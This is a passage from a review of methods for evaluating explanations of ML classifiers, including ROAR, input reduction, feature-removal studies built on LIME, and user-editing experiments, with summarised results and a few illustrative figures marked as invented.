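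They found a similar effect in real pictures. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, but it makes the deleted pixels form solid patches, and deleting a solid patch destroys more of the information in a picture than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. In photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Blurring the explanations with a standard filter improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. The same effect may partly explain a surprising result in the original benchmark, where three popular methods did worse than random deletion and two others did far better. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two better methods tended to delete whole objects.

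Deletion can even create new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem, caused by negative scores. Suppose that wheels appear in pictures of both cars and trucks, and that a model treats them mainly as evidence for trucks. ROAR deletes the wheels from truck pictures, where they have high scores, but leaves them in car pictures, where their scores are negative. Wheels now appear only in pictures of cars, so a retrained model can use them to recognise a car. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the explanation looks worse than it is.

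Cai and colleagues propose several changes to the test:

- Researchers can rank features by the size of their scores regardless of sign, so that strongly negative ones also go.
- They can keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest. A good explanation is then one that preserves accuracy, and it no longer has to find every informative feature in the data.
- Instead of training a new model from scratch, they can briefly continue training the old one on the altered inputs. In the most restricted version, only the last layer changes, so the test stays close to the model that the explanation describes. This version is also about 100 times faster than keeping the top features and retraining in full.

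In tests by Cai and colleagues on three small image datasets, ROAR ranked three gradient-based methods below random deletion. When they kept the top features instead, a method called integrated gradients came first, as they had expected from its theory. This is weak support for their test, since a test of explanations should be able to overturn such expectations. On a larger network of a different design, integrated gradients did no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features and retraining, but this barely separated good methods from bad ones. Even so, adjusting only the last layer is a sensible compromise for studying a particular model, because the rest of the model stays the same.

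### Deleting the least important word until little is left

Most tests of feature attributions delete the words with the highest scores. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did the opposite, in a procedure they call input reduction:

1. They measure the importance of each word by how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when that word is missing. In practice they estimate this from the model's gradient, which is faster.
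2. They delete the least important word.
3. They score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping before a deletion would change the model's answer.

Input reduction can leave only words that a reader would not expect to matter. In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

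Feng and colleagues tried three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In all three, they could often reduce the text to one or two words. They then showed crowd workers either the original or the reduced text of 200 examples from each task. With the reduced text, the workers' score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on paragraph questions and from 76% to 41% on picture questions. The model answered all the examples correctly in both versions, because the researchers had chosen examples it got right and removed words only if its answer stayed the same. Other workers showed no clear preference between the reduced texts and texts cut at random to the same length.

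The word "Broncos" in the table at the start of this section comes from one of these examples. The question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named practice grounds for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first. Without it, a person could not have known which team the question was about, but the model kept giving the right answer with about the same confidence. The low score was accurate, and it revealed a fault in the model.

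A word's score can also change sharply as other words are deleted. In another example, "advertisement" went from the most important word in a question to the least important after the deletion of one other word that had seemed not to matter. Low scores are therefore a poor guide to what will happen if someone deletes all the low-scoring words at once, because each score applies only while the other words are still there.

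Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure when a question makes no sense. The unfamiliar-input objection applies here too. A model trained on full questions was not trained on "did" alone, so its answer to that fragment may be poor evidence of how it handles the whole question. When the researchers trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts, accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, but the average length of the reduced questions about paragraphs rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words.

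### Predictive words that look irrelevant

People's judgement about the task can also be wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews per category. Some of the most useful words predicted the opposite of the sentiment they seem to express. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" predicted a negative review, because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it does not.

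A sensible user might well remove "problems" if it were listed as evidence for a positive review. Qu and colleagues came close to testing this. They chose words that looked wrong or neutral but were useful, because removing any one of them made a classifier significantly worse. They then showed four of these words to each of 300 online participants, who judged whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

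The 50 participants who had no help got the direction right half the time, the same as guessing. In only half of those cases did they also say "yes" to using the word as evidence, so they were right on both questions 25% of the time. The other groups saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, examples of reviews, common phrases containing the word, or a combination. Participants who had the pie chart did significantly better on both questions, and those who had it together with examples or phrases did best. The chart alone didn't help participants explain why the word was predictive, and they didn't find it especially helpful or trustworthy. No form of help made participants more confident in their answers.

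Participants in a feature-removal study would benefit from a warning about such words, and a program may be able to provide it. Qu and colleagues had a language model estimate how positive each of 600 words would seem to people, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's own judgements. Comparing such estimates with a classifier's weights would pick out words like "problems" before anyone deletes them.

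Deciding which of the flagged words should stay is harder. Qu and colleagues give "host" and "posting" from the religion classifier as further examples of puzzling features, and to a user they look much like "problems". But "posting", unlike "problems", is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Qu and colleagues' test can't distinguish words like "posting" from words like "problems", because removing a spurious word also lowers accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, as it did for the religion classifier.

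Without data from another source, a user has to work out why a word predicts the label. For example, "without any problems" would predict the label of reviews on any website, whereas a line in a message header has no counterpart outside the newsgroups. But people can also find reasons where there are none. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they were predictive, and the participants made up explanations for those too.

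## What an accuracy gain after removal shows about the explanation

The usual argument from a successful feature-removal study is that the explanation was useful because users who saw it deleted the features that looked unimportant, and the model then did better on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues reason this way when they call their deletion experiment "an example of how explanations make it easy to improve an untrustworthy classifier".

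The argument leaves out up to four premises, depending on what someone means by "useful":

- The explanation produced the gain, and users would not have achieved it with their own knowledge alone. Any claim that the explanation helped depends on this.
- Users had to understand the model to choose the right features. Otherwise the gain is no evidence that the explanation helped anyone understand the model.
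- A better explanation would have led to a larger gain. Researchers need this if they want to rank explanation methods by the accuracy that users reach with them.
- An explanation that helps people delete features will also help them with other tasks. A general recommendation of the method depends on this.

### What users could have done without the explanation

The workers in the LIME experiment judged words only by their meaning, so they could have judged words from any other list in the same way. Some lists that are very easy to compute would have included "Posting". Counting how often each word occurs in each class would put it near the top, because almost all the posts that contain it come from the atheism group.

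Names alone can be enough to choose features well. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong (2024) gave language models only the names of a dataset's features and a description of the task, such as predicting heart failure, without the data or an explanation. The features they chose worked about as well as those chosen by the LASSO, a standard statistical method that uses the training data. However, the models' task was to find useful features rather than misleading ones, and crowd workers may not do as well.

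Researchers can measure what an explanation adds by giving other users the same task with a different list. In this table, 57.3% is the religion classifier's real accuracy on web pages before any deletions. All the other accuracies are invented.

| Group | What users see | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| No deletions | Nothing | 57.3% |
| Plain list | Ten words drawn at random from each document | 62.3% (invented) |
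| Placebo explanation | The same words, with random scores shown as coloured bars | 62.8% (invented) |
| Global list | The words with the most weight in the model as a whole | 66.8% (invented) |
| LIME | LIME's ten words for each document, with their scores | 67.3% (invented) |

With these numbers, a study without control groups would report a gain of 10 percentage points, which breaks down as follows:

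67.3 − 57.3 = (62.3 − 57.3) + (62.8 − 62.3) + (67.3 − 62.8) = 5.0 + 0.5 + 4.5

Accuracy rises by 5 points when users work from a list that contains no information about the model. Another 0.5 comes from how an explanation looks, which might make people take more care or delete more boldly. The remaining 4.5 points come from LIME's information about the model. Users with the global list get 4 of those, so explaining predictions one by one adds only half a point here.

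The breakdown doesn't separate LIME's contribution from that of the users' knowledge. People who knew nothing about religion might gain nothing from LIME's lists, in which case all 10 points depend on the users' knowledge and 4.5 of them also depend on LIME. The comparison measures how much LIME adds for people who already have that knowledge, which is what someone deciding whether to use it would want to know.

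Some of these groups need careful setup. The religion classifier's boundary between the classes is curved, so it has no single weight for each word. Researchers could make a global list by training a linear model to imitate the classifier and using the linear model's largest weights, as Arora, Pruthi and colleagues did for a neural network in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used explanations of a different prediction as placebos. That would work badly here because LIME's list for another post may well contain "Posting" too. Random words with random scores are safer.

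*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports that most studies compare an explanation with no explanation. It also describes a proposal to use placebos instead, because people are more willing to go along with a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. Few researchers have done this, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). A checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) calls for a group without explanations and, if the study compares several methods, another group with, for example, random explanations. Researchers also need to score the placebo group on the task rather than ask for its opinion, because participants in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) were about as satisfied with placebos as with informative explanations but did worse on puzzles.

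Groups may also differ in how much they delete. In the LIME experiment, workers deleted more words when the algorithm chose the documents, so the extra deletions may partly explain the better results with the algorithm. Researchers can check whether the number of deletions matters by having a program delete the same number of features at random.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) includes such a check. Its image classifiers score a picture on named concepts, such as "dog" or "stripes", and then compute a weighted sum of the scores. In each of nine tests, the training pictures of one class also showed something misleading. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards did not. Thirty volunteer machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for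 that class and chose which to delete. They deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per classifier.

| Who or what chose the deletions | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No deletions | 62.0% |
| A program, at random from the same ten concepts | 60.4% |
| The volunteers | 71.9% |
| A program that used the test data to find the most helpful deletions | 74.0% |

Random deletions slightly lowered accuracy overall, while the volunteers' deletions achieved over 80% of the gain of the program that could see the test data, so the volunteers' judgement clearly mattered. But the random deletions came from the same list of ten concepts that the volunteers saw, so this comparison measures what the volunteers contributed, not what the explanation contributed. To measure the explanation's contribution, researchers would have to show volunteers a different list, such as ten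 concepts with little weight.

Defenders of removal studies can fairly reply that the studies are meant to use people's knowledge. Nobody can read through a vocabulary of thousands of words, and an explanation directs attention to the few that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. This would be very hard to notice in the raw data but obvious in a list of the features behind a prediction. Research on automatic feature selection gives the reply some support. Li and Xiu (2025) found in *LLM4FS* that combining a language model's knowledge with statistical methods selected features better than either did alone. The reply may well be right for large vocabularies. If so, the LIME group would clearly beat a plain-list group, but the original experiment didn't include one.

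### Success without understanding

A user can improve a classifier by removing features without being able to predict how the original classifier labels a post. For example, a user who knows about religion could ignore LIME's scores and delete every listed word that isn't about religion. She would remove "Posting", "Host" and "Keith" and keep "God" and "church", and the retrained classifier would do better on web pages. If she then saw a devout post with the usual header, she would expect the original classifier to label it Christianity because of the content, but the header may lead it to choose atheism. She wouldn't have learned which class "Posting" counts towards, or that it counts for more than "have".

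A user might predict the repaired classifier more accurately, but only because her deletions have made it rely on words she would use herself. A test of her understanding should therefore use the original classifier.

An engineer might have a classifier that uses 20 words, all relevant to religion, and know every weight well enough to work out the answer for any document by hand. He has nothing to delete, so his accuracy gain is zero, and if he follows instructions to delete something anyway, he will probably make the classifier worse. Improving a model by deleting features is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding it.

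An accuracy gain could still be a useful sign of understanding if the two usually went together. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) measured both in one experiment, reported in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Their 77 participants had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. Forty saw explanations and could label messages, add or remove words, and change the words' weights. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages. Afterwards, everyone took a written test on how such a program would classify some new messages and why. The group with explanations averaged 15.8 out of 24 on the test, against 10.4 for the other group, and their programs had an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77.

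Across all participants, test scores and F1 scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28, so differences in one accounted for about 8% of the differences in the other. Even this may overstate the link. Participants who got explanations also got the editing tools. If the explanations raised test scores and the tools raised F1 scores, the two would be correlated even if understanding had no effect on F1. The group with explanations could also see a chart of important words during the written test.

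The result also changed with the features the program used. During the experiment, the program started with only ten words. Kulesza and colleagues later let it use all the words in the messages that participants had labelled. The group without explanations, which understood less, then had the better programs, at 0.94 against 0.87, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages.

An earlier experiment, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), found a similarly weak connection. About half of the 62 participants got an extra 15-minute lesson on how a music recommender worked, and then everyone could adjust it for five days. The lesson improved understanding, but how well participants understood the recommender didn't predict how satisfied they were with its playlists. Those whose understanding improved over the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile,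 though this explained only 7% of the variation.

In Arora and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped people change a model's answers but not predict them. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a neural network less confident in classifying them as genuine or fake. Some had practised with highlighted words and a list of the most important words, both taken from a linear model that imitated the network. On new reviews without this help, they reversed the network's classification 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people who had practised without explanations. They were no better than that group at guessing the classification before editing.

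Arora and colleagues argue that predicting a model is very hard after a few examples, and that people who know a handful of the words it relies on have understood part of it, even if they predict it poorly. This defence is reasonable, and it would also apply to deletion if users learned some of those words. Researchers could test this by taking the lists away after the deletions and asking users which class "Posting" had counted towards, then asking the same of users who had seen only a plain list.

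### When a more faithful explanation makes no difference

Let S be the set of words an explanation shows and J the set of words a user would judge irrelevant. A user who judges words by their meaning deletes the words in both sets, S ∩ J. The explanation affects the retrained classifier only through these deletions, so any two explanations with the same S ∩ J lead to the same accuracy. For example, such a user would delete "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" whether the explanation scored them accurately or reversed their signs and scrambled their order.

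A less faithful explanation can lead to a larger accuracy gain. Suppose a classifier relies on "Posting" and ignores "Host", which occurs in the same headers. A faithful list contains only "Posting". Users delete it, the retrained classifier switches to "Host", and accuracy hardly changes. If the list wrongly includes "Host" too, users delete both words and get a better classifier. Further rounds of deletion would reduce this advantage, because a faithful list would include "Host" in the next round.

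The deletion experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues used only LIME, so it could not rank explanation methods. In a separate experiment, workers choosing between two classifiers tended to pick the better one even with lists from the greedy method, although that method had found fewer of the words that simple models used.

Users may also misread the scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues gave random colours to the words in 150 sentences from reviews and asked 50 crowd workers how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Colour had by far the largest effect on the answers. But workers also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they were partly reporting what they would have found important themselves. One worker, unsure why a red full stop would matter, rated it only 3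 out of 7. Judging words this way makes different explanations look more alike to users, though the large effect of colour suggests that users still notice big differences.

A removal study should at least distinguish a good explanation from a terrible one. If an explanation shows only ten words per document, a method that picks them at random will show users few of the words that matter. To find out how small a difference the test can detect, researchers could damage LIME's explanations by known amounts. They could replace a quarter, half or all of LIME's words with random ones for some groups of users, and show another group LIME's words with the scores shuffled. If accuracy after removal falls steadily as more words are replaced, the test can rank methods by how well they find important words. It can't rank them by the accuracy of their scores if shuffling the scores makes no difference.

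### Faults that users cannot see, name or separate

Deletion works well against header words because users can see "Posting" in the list, say what is wrong with it, and remove it without removing anything else. With many other faults, users can't do at least one of these things.

A classifier might rely on how blurred the background of a picture is, which viewers will hardly notice unless they are looking for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on signals planted in the pictures, then tested whether three types of explanation, including feature attributions, would reveal a signal to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals like background blur. Feature attributions could also point to a signal that the model did not use,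 and a user who believed them would delete a harmless feature. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations reveal such signals and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods. But even if an explanation looks different when a model relies on blur, the user still has to work out that blur is the reason.

Other faults involve unnamed features, which users cannot judge for relevance. Many text models represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and nobody can say whether the 57th number is relevant to religion.

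Some faults are easy to see but hard to isolate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so there is no single patch to delete. Information about a deleted feature can also remain elsewhere in the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a second version of their classifiers, which adds a correction based on the network's unnamed internal signals. When they removed a concept they knew to be misleading and scaled up the remaining weights, accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in the plain version but by only 5.8 in the second. They suggest that the unnamed signals still carried information about the concept. However, the volunteers improved the two versions by almost the same amount, 9.9 and 9.4 points, so the leftover information doesn't always matter much.

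Some models are faulty because their training labels are wrong, and deleting features is the wrong way to fix them. Three of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed dealt with wrong labels, and in all three the feedback consisted of labels rather than words.

Success at deletion is also weak evidence that an explanation is good for uses that depend on its scores. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. An explanation with all the signs reversed could do well in a deletion study, but it would mislead the doctor.

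LIME did not help with every task. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, people who had practised with LIME's explanations were no better at reversing the network's verdicts than people who had practised without any. The model, the task and the users' knowledge all differed from those in the religion experiment. Arora and colleagues chose fake reviews because people are bad at spotting them and so have few preconceptions about which words matter. If researchers run deletion studies only on tasks users already know how to do, explanations may look more helpful than they would be elsewhere.

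Researchers could test whether explanations that help users remove unimportant features also help with other tasks. They could plant several kinds of fault in otherwise similar models and give the same explanations to groups with different tasks. If the explanation methods that do best at removal also do best at the other tasks, a removal study would be a reasonable substitute for studies of those tasks.

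### Repairing a model as a use in itself

The best defence of the LIME experiment is that it doesn't need most of these premises. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether non-experts could improve a classifier, and the non-experts did so in under 11 minutes. Someone who needs a working classifier has no reason to care whether the non-experts understood it, whether another explanation would have worked as well, or whether LIME would help a doctor.

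This supports the experiment's narrower conclusion, but the paper's abstract also claims that understanding the reasons behind predictions provides insights that can turn an untrustworthy model into a trustworthy one. Workers who judged words by their meaning are weak evidence for that broader claim, because they may have improved the classifier without understanding the reasons behind its predictions.

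The narrower claim still needs a comparison, since LIME is only worth using if no method that takes less computation works as well. In the paper's simulations, LIME ran the classifier on 15,000 altered copies of a document to explain one prediction. For a large image network, a single explanation took about ten minutes. Counting the words in each class takes almost no computation. Hase and Shen argue that researchers who offer a method for finding faults in models should compare it with CheckList, in which people test a model on small, simple cases, much as programmers test software. They concede that this would require expensive studies with expert users. It would cost much less to add another group of crowd workers to the LIME experiment and give them the same ten documents, the same 11 minutes, and a list of the words whose frequency differs most between the two classes.

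## Experiments on whether people improve models by removing features

The religion classifier had a known fault. Wu and colleagues tested feature removal on models with no known fault, a more common situation, and found that it did not improve them.

The participants had to help a model tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, they saw ten review fragments containing it and the model's performance scores with and without the word. They then marked the word as relevant or not relevant. They saw no feature attributions, so the results concern the task of deleting features and are not evidence for or against LIME or any other explanation method.

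### Meaning outweighs performance scores

In the first study, 100 crowd workers judged 56 words each. They thought they were helping a real model, but there was no model, and Wu and colleagues had made up the scores so that some would conflict with a word's meaning. "Awful" came with a score of 97 if the model used it and 51 if it did not, as one would expect. The scores for "amazing" were 52 and 94, which implied that using the word made the model worse, even though the word should be useful.

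The researchers looked up each word's polarity, meaning how strongly positive or negative it is, in a dictionary made for this purpose. They then fitted a model of the workers' decisions:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 S + 3.464 P − 0.621 S × P

P is the word's polarity and S is how much higher the score was with the word than without it, both on normalised scales. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of answering "relevant" and the chance of answering "not relevant". If P and S are both zero, the formula gives a 21% chance of "relevant". Raising S to 1 brings this to 44%, so people would usually still answer "not relevant" for a neutral word with a good score. Raising P to 1 instead brings it to 90%, and the chance is still 85% if the score counts against the word, with S at −1.

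People therefore judged words mainly by their meaning, even when they could see information about the model's performance. The formula may understate how much they did this, because the dictionary doesn't account for context. For example, it treats "Oscar" as neutral, although the word is high praise in a film review.

### Editing real models

In the second study, 25 students and researchers with some training in machine learning edited real models. Each edited a different random forest, trained on 400 reviews with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. They judged the 56 features that best separated the two classes in the training data. For each feature, the program trained one forest with it and one without it, tested both on 100 other reviews, and showed the two F1 scores. If the participant rejected the feature, the program deleted it before showing the next one.

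Wu and colleagues kept back another 2,500 reviews for a final test:

| Test data | Average F1 before editing | Average F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 reviews behind the scores that participants saw | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| The 2,500 unseen reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw their models improve by 0.04, while performance on new reviews fell by 0.011. Wu and colleagues found that this fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). Their figures appear inconsistent, because a fall of that size among 25 people, with the standard deviation they report, would normally be significant. Either way, there is no sign of a gain. The forests' performance rose and fell from one decision to the next, and the researchers found nothing that distinguished the participants who ended up with better forests.

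The choice of words made a gain less likely because participants saw the most informative features in the training data and rejected 28 of the 56 on average. The study compared each forest only with the same forest before the removals. It had no group in which a program rejected 28 features at random, so it cannot show whether the participants' judgement was better than chance.

### Overfitting by people

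Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rows to overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in particular data. Suppose two versions of a model each classify 77% of all reviews correctly. On any 100 reviews, each will get about 77 right, give or take 4. A user who keeps whichever version scores higher will often be choosing based on luck, and after many such choices the visible score will have risen without any real improvement in the model.

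The scores in this study probably contained a lot of luck. Including or excluding one feature out of 6,460 changed the F1 score by more than 0.04 on average, a large change for a single word. But participants did not follow the scores closely. According to the scores, about 26 of the 56 features should have been rejected. Participants rejected 28, but only 14 of these were among the 26, about as many as the 13 expected by chance. Overfitting to the scores may therefore be only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also warn that people may instead trust their own knowledge of words too much.

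People can also overfit without seeing any test scores. If a program shows users what it has learned and they repeat it back, the program may count the same evidence twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data and propose a correction. Let m be the program's estimate, from the training data, of the probability that a word is relevant, and let f be the user's answer after seeing m. If the user has combined m with her own knowledge by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then what she has added is

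k = [f / (1 − f)] ÷ [m / (1 − m)]

For the word "best", the program's estimate was 0.89 and the users' average answer was 0.90. The odds are 8.1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so k is only 1.1, and the users had added almost no information. If the program treated their answer as independent evidence, it would multiply the two odds and get 73 to 1. For "recommend", the estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, so k is about 15, and the users had added information that the program lacked.

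Daee and colleagues tested the correction on a model trained on 500 reviews to predict the star ratings of kitchen products. They asked 48 students and researchers how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant, and analysed the answers of 45. Only about half of these participants saw the program's estimates.

| Feedback used | Mean squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Answers from people who had not seen the estimates | 1.749 |
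| Answers from people who had seen them, used directly | 1.744 |
| The same answers after the correction | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates, and increased the average benefit of their feedback by about 40%. Before the correction, showing people the estimates had made almost no difference. The method assumes that people combine evidence rationally. Daee and colleagues admit that people often do not, but the method worked well enough here.

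Double counting is a risk mainly when users agree with the model. A user who deletes "Posting" from the religion classifier contradicts the training data, so she cannot be repeating what the model learned from that data.

### Small and large training sets

To find out whether their result depended on the particular task, Wu and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users. They ran every combination of the following choices 100 times, which makes 97,200 runs:

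- The simulated user decided by polarity alone, by the score alone, or by a mixture with the weights found for the 25 practitioners.
- It deleted features, replaced single words with longer phrases that contained them, or changed whatever features had caused a particular document to be misclassified.
- The data were film reviews, tweets or emails that might be spam, in samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000.
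- The model was one of three common kinds of classifier, each with four settings of a penalty against overfitting.

Each run continued until the simulated user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so the results were not affected by people tiring and stopping early. None of the three ways of deciding reliably changed F1 overall. Simulated users who ignored the scores did no better than those who relied on them entirely, which is further evidence that chasing scores was not the only problem.

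Editing helped slightly with 500 examples, had no clear effect with 1,000 and did slight harm with 5,000. Editing also looked helpful when the penalty against overfitting was very strong, but only because the models were poor to begin with. In a pilot with five training examples, the simulated users improved models that were still close to guessing. The amount of data affected the final F1 score much more than editing did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that people's time may be better spent labelling more examples.

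An experiment with very few labels gave a much more favourable result. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones asked eight people to judge words for five classification tasks, such as telling posts about cars from posts about motorcycles. For each task, they mixed the 20 words that were most informative in the full set of labelled documents with much less informative ones. People recognised 65% of the top 20, while a classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found only 38%. People took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document.

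The researchers then used these judgements to simulate a user who marks relevant words while labelling documents, and compared this with the same learning procedure using labelled documents only. Averaged over the five tasks, marking words raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.56 after seven documents and from 0.51 to 0.67 after 22. For cars and motorcycles, the gain shrank from 0.25 to 0.02 between those two points. Seven documents give a classifier little evidence about which words matter, so a person's hints help a lot. As labels accumulate, the classifier learns which words are useful from the documents alone, and with 1,000 labelled documents it did best with the whole vocabulary.

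Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the values of relevant words by ten and left the others unchanged, because they expected mistakes and did not want to lose useful words. An error therefore does less harm than in a removal study, where a wrongly rejected word is gone. Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, likewise had people point out useful words instead of deleting bad ones. Their 43 participants, who had no background in machine learning, could highlight any text in 24 newsgroup posts. Adding this information consistently improved the classifiers, although the participants' choices were noisier than those of a program that knew all the labels.

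*No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, reports two experiments, with 180 participants each, in which the size of the training set also mattered. The classifier sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball. In each experiment, about 60 people named the three most useful words in each of 20 emails, and the researchers adjusted the classifier's weights for those words. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% when the classifier had learned from 16 emails, but only from 94.4% to 95.8% when it had learned from 200. The stronger classifier had less room to improve, but the feedback also removed a smaller share of its errors, about 25% compared with 41%.

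Half of these people saw an explanation that highlighted the three words that most influenced the classifier's decision. The other half saw the same emails without highlighting. The LIME experiment lacked this comparison. The explanation made almost no difference, since the two groups' average gains were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. People who know about hockey can name hockey words without help, but deletion may depend more on an explanation, because users have to find out which irrelevant words the model relies on before they can reject them.

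### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues tested explanatory debugging, in which a program explains its predictions and the user corrects the explanation. People who could edit their sports classifier this way improved it more than people who could only label messages, as long as the classifier used few words.

The program started with only ten labelled messages and chose its ten words from them. Participants with the editing tools removed an average of 7.4 of those words. With so few messages, some of the words had probably appeared more often in one class by accident, so the participants' knowledge of sport was more reliable than the program's evidence. Overall, participants added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and changed weights 18.3 times, so only about one change in seven was a removal. The experiment therefore supports letting people edit features, but it provides little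 evidence about the effect of removal alone.

The edited programs ended up with about 36 words, while the others stayed at ten. The number of words alone probably does not explain the result, because Kulesza and colleagues had found that the program did no better when it automatically chose up to 50. Each action by a participant with the editing tools also improved F1 about twice as much as each label from the other group.

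The written test afterwards measured participants' mental models, meaning their ideas of how the program worked. In each of its 12 messages, only one thing decided the answer:

| What decided the classification | Average score with explanations (out of 8) | Average score without |
|---|---|---|
| A word obviously related to the topic | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| A word with no obvious relation to the topic | 6.8 | 2.8 |
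| Which topic had more messages in the training data | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Most of the difference comes from the second row, where the group with explanations could look up words in their chart during the test. The chart would have been less help with the third row, where most people in both groups got nothing right. Participants had learned that the program used words that seemed irrelevant, but few fully understood how it worked.

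### Disabling hidden features

Deep networks do not give users a list of words to edit, since they combine words into internal signals. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had people disable these hidden features in small text classifiers. Each classifier computed 30 hidden features, which responded to phrases of two to four words. The method works in four steps:

1. For each hidden feature, the program collects the phrases in the training data that activate it most and displays them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type.
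2. Ten crowd workers say which class the word cloud suggests, if any.
3. If the majority does not choose the class that the feature supports in the model, the program sets the feature's weights to zero.
4. The program retrains the last layer on the original data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

A preliminary experiment tested whether people could judge hidden features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 restaurant reviews and ranked the classifiers' features by workers' ratings. Disabling the ten worst features raised the average F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, while disabling the ten best lowered it to 0.676. Both changes removed ten features, so the difference must come from which features were removed. With product reviews in four categories, disabling the ten worst lowered F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those features were somewhat useful.

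The ratings were much less informative for another kind of network, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. Disabling its ten best-rated features lowered F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not accurately show what these features did. If so, the quality of the explanations affected the outcome of removal, though the features also overlapped so much that removing any ten of them had little effect.

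The main test of generalisation used two tasks. The first was to classify the newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism. The posts no longer had headers but still contained the names of frequent posters, and the shifted test set was the web pages on religion. The second task was to tell positive from negative reviews of clothing, and one of the shifted test sets was reviews of music. The clothing data had no obvious fault. Based on workers' answers, the program disabled about 14 of the 30 features in the first task and 6 in the second.

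| Training data | Change in F1 on data from the same source | Change in F1 on data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on religion, with a known fault | −0.025 (0.853 to 0.828) | +0.068 (0.731 to 0.799) |
| Clothing reviews, with no obvious fault | −0.006 (0.862 to 0.856) | +0.006 (0.695 to 0.701) |

These figures are averages over three networks per task and compare the edited networks with the originals. No group disabled features without seeing the word clouds, so the experiment does not measure how much the word clouds contributed.

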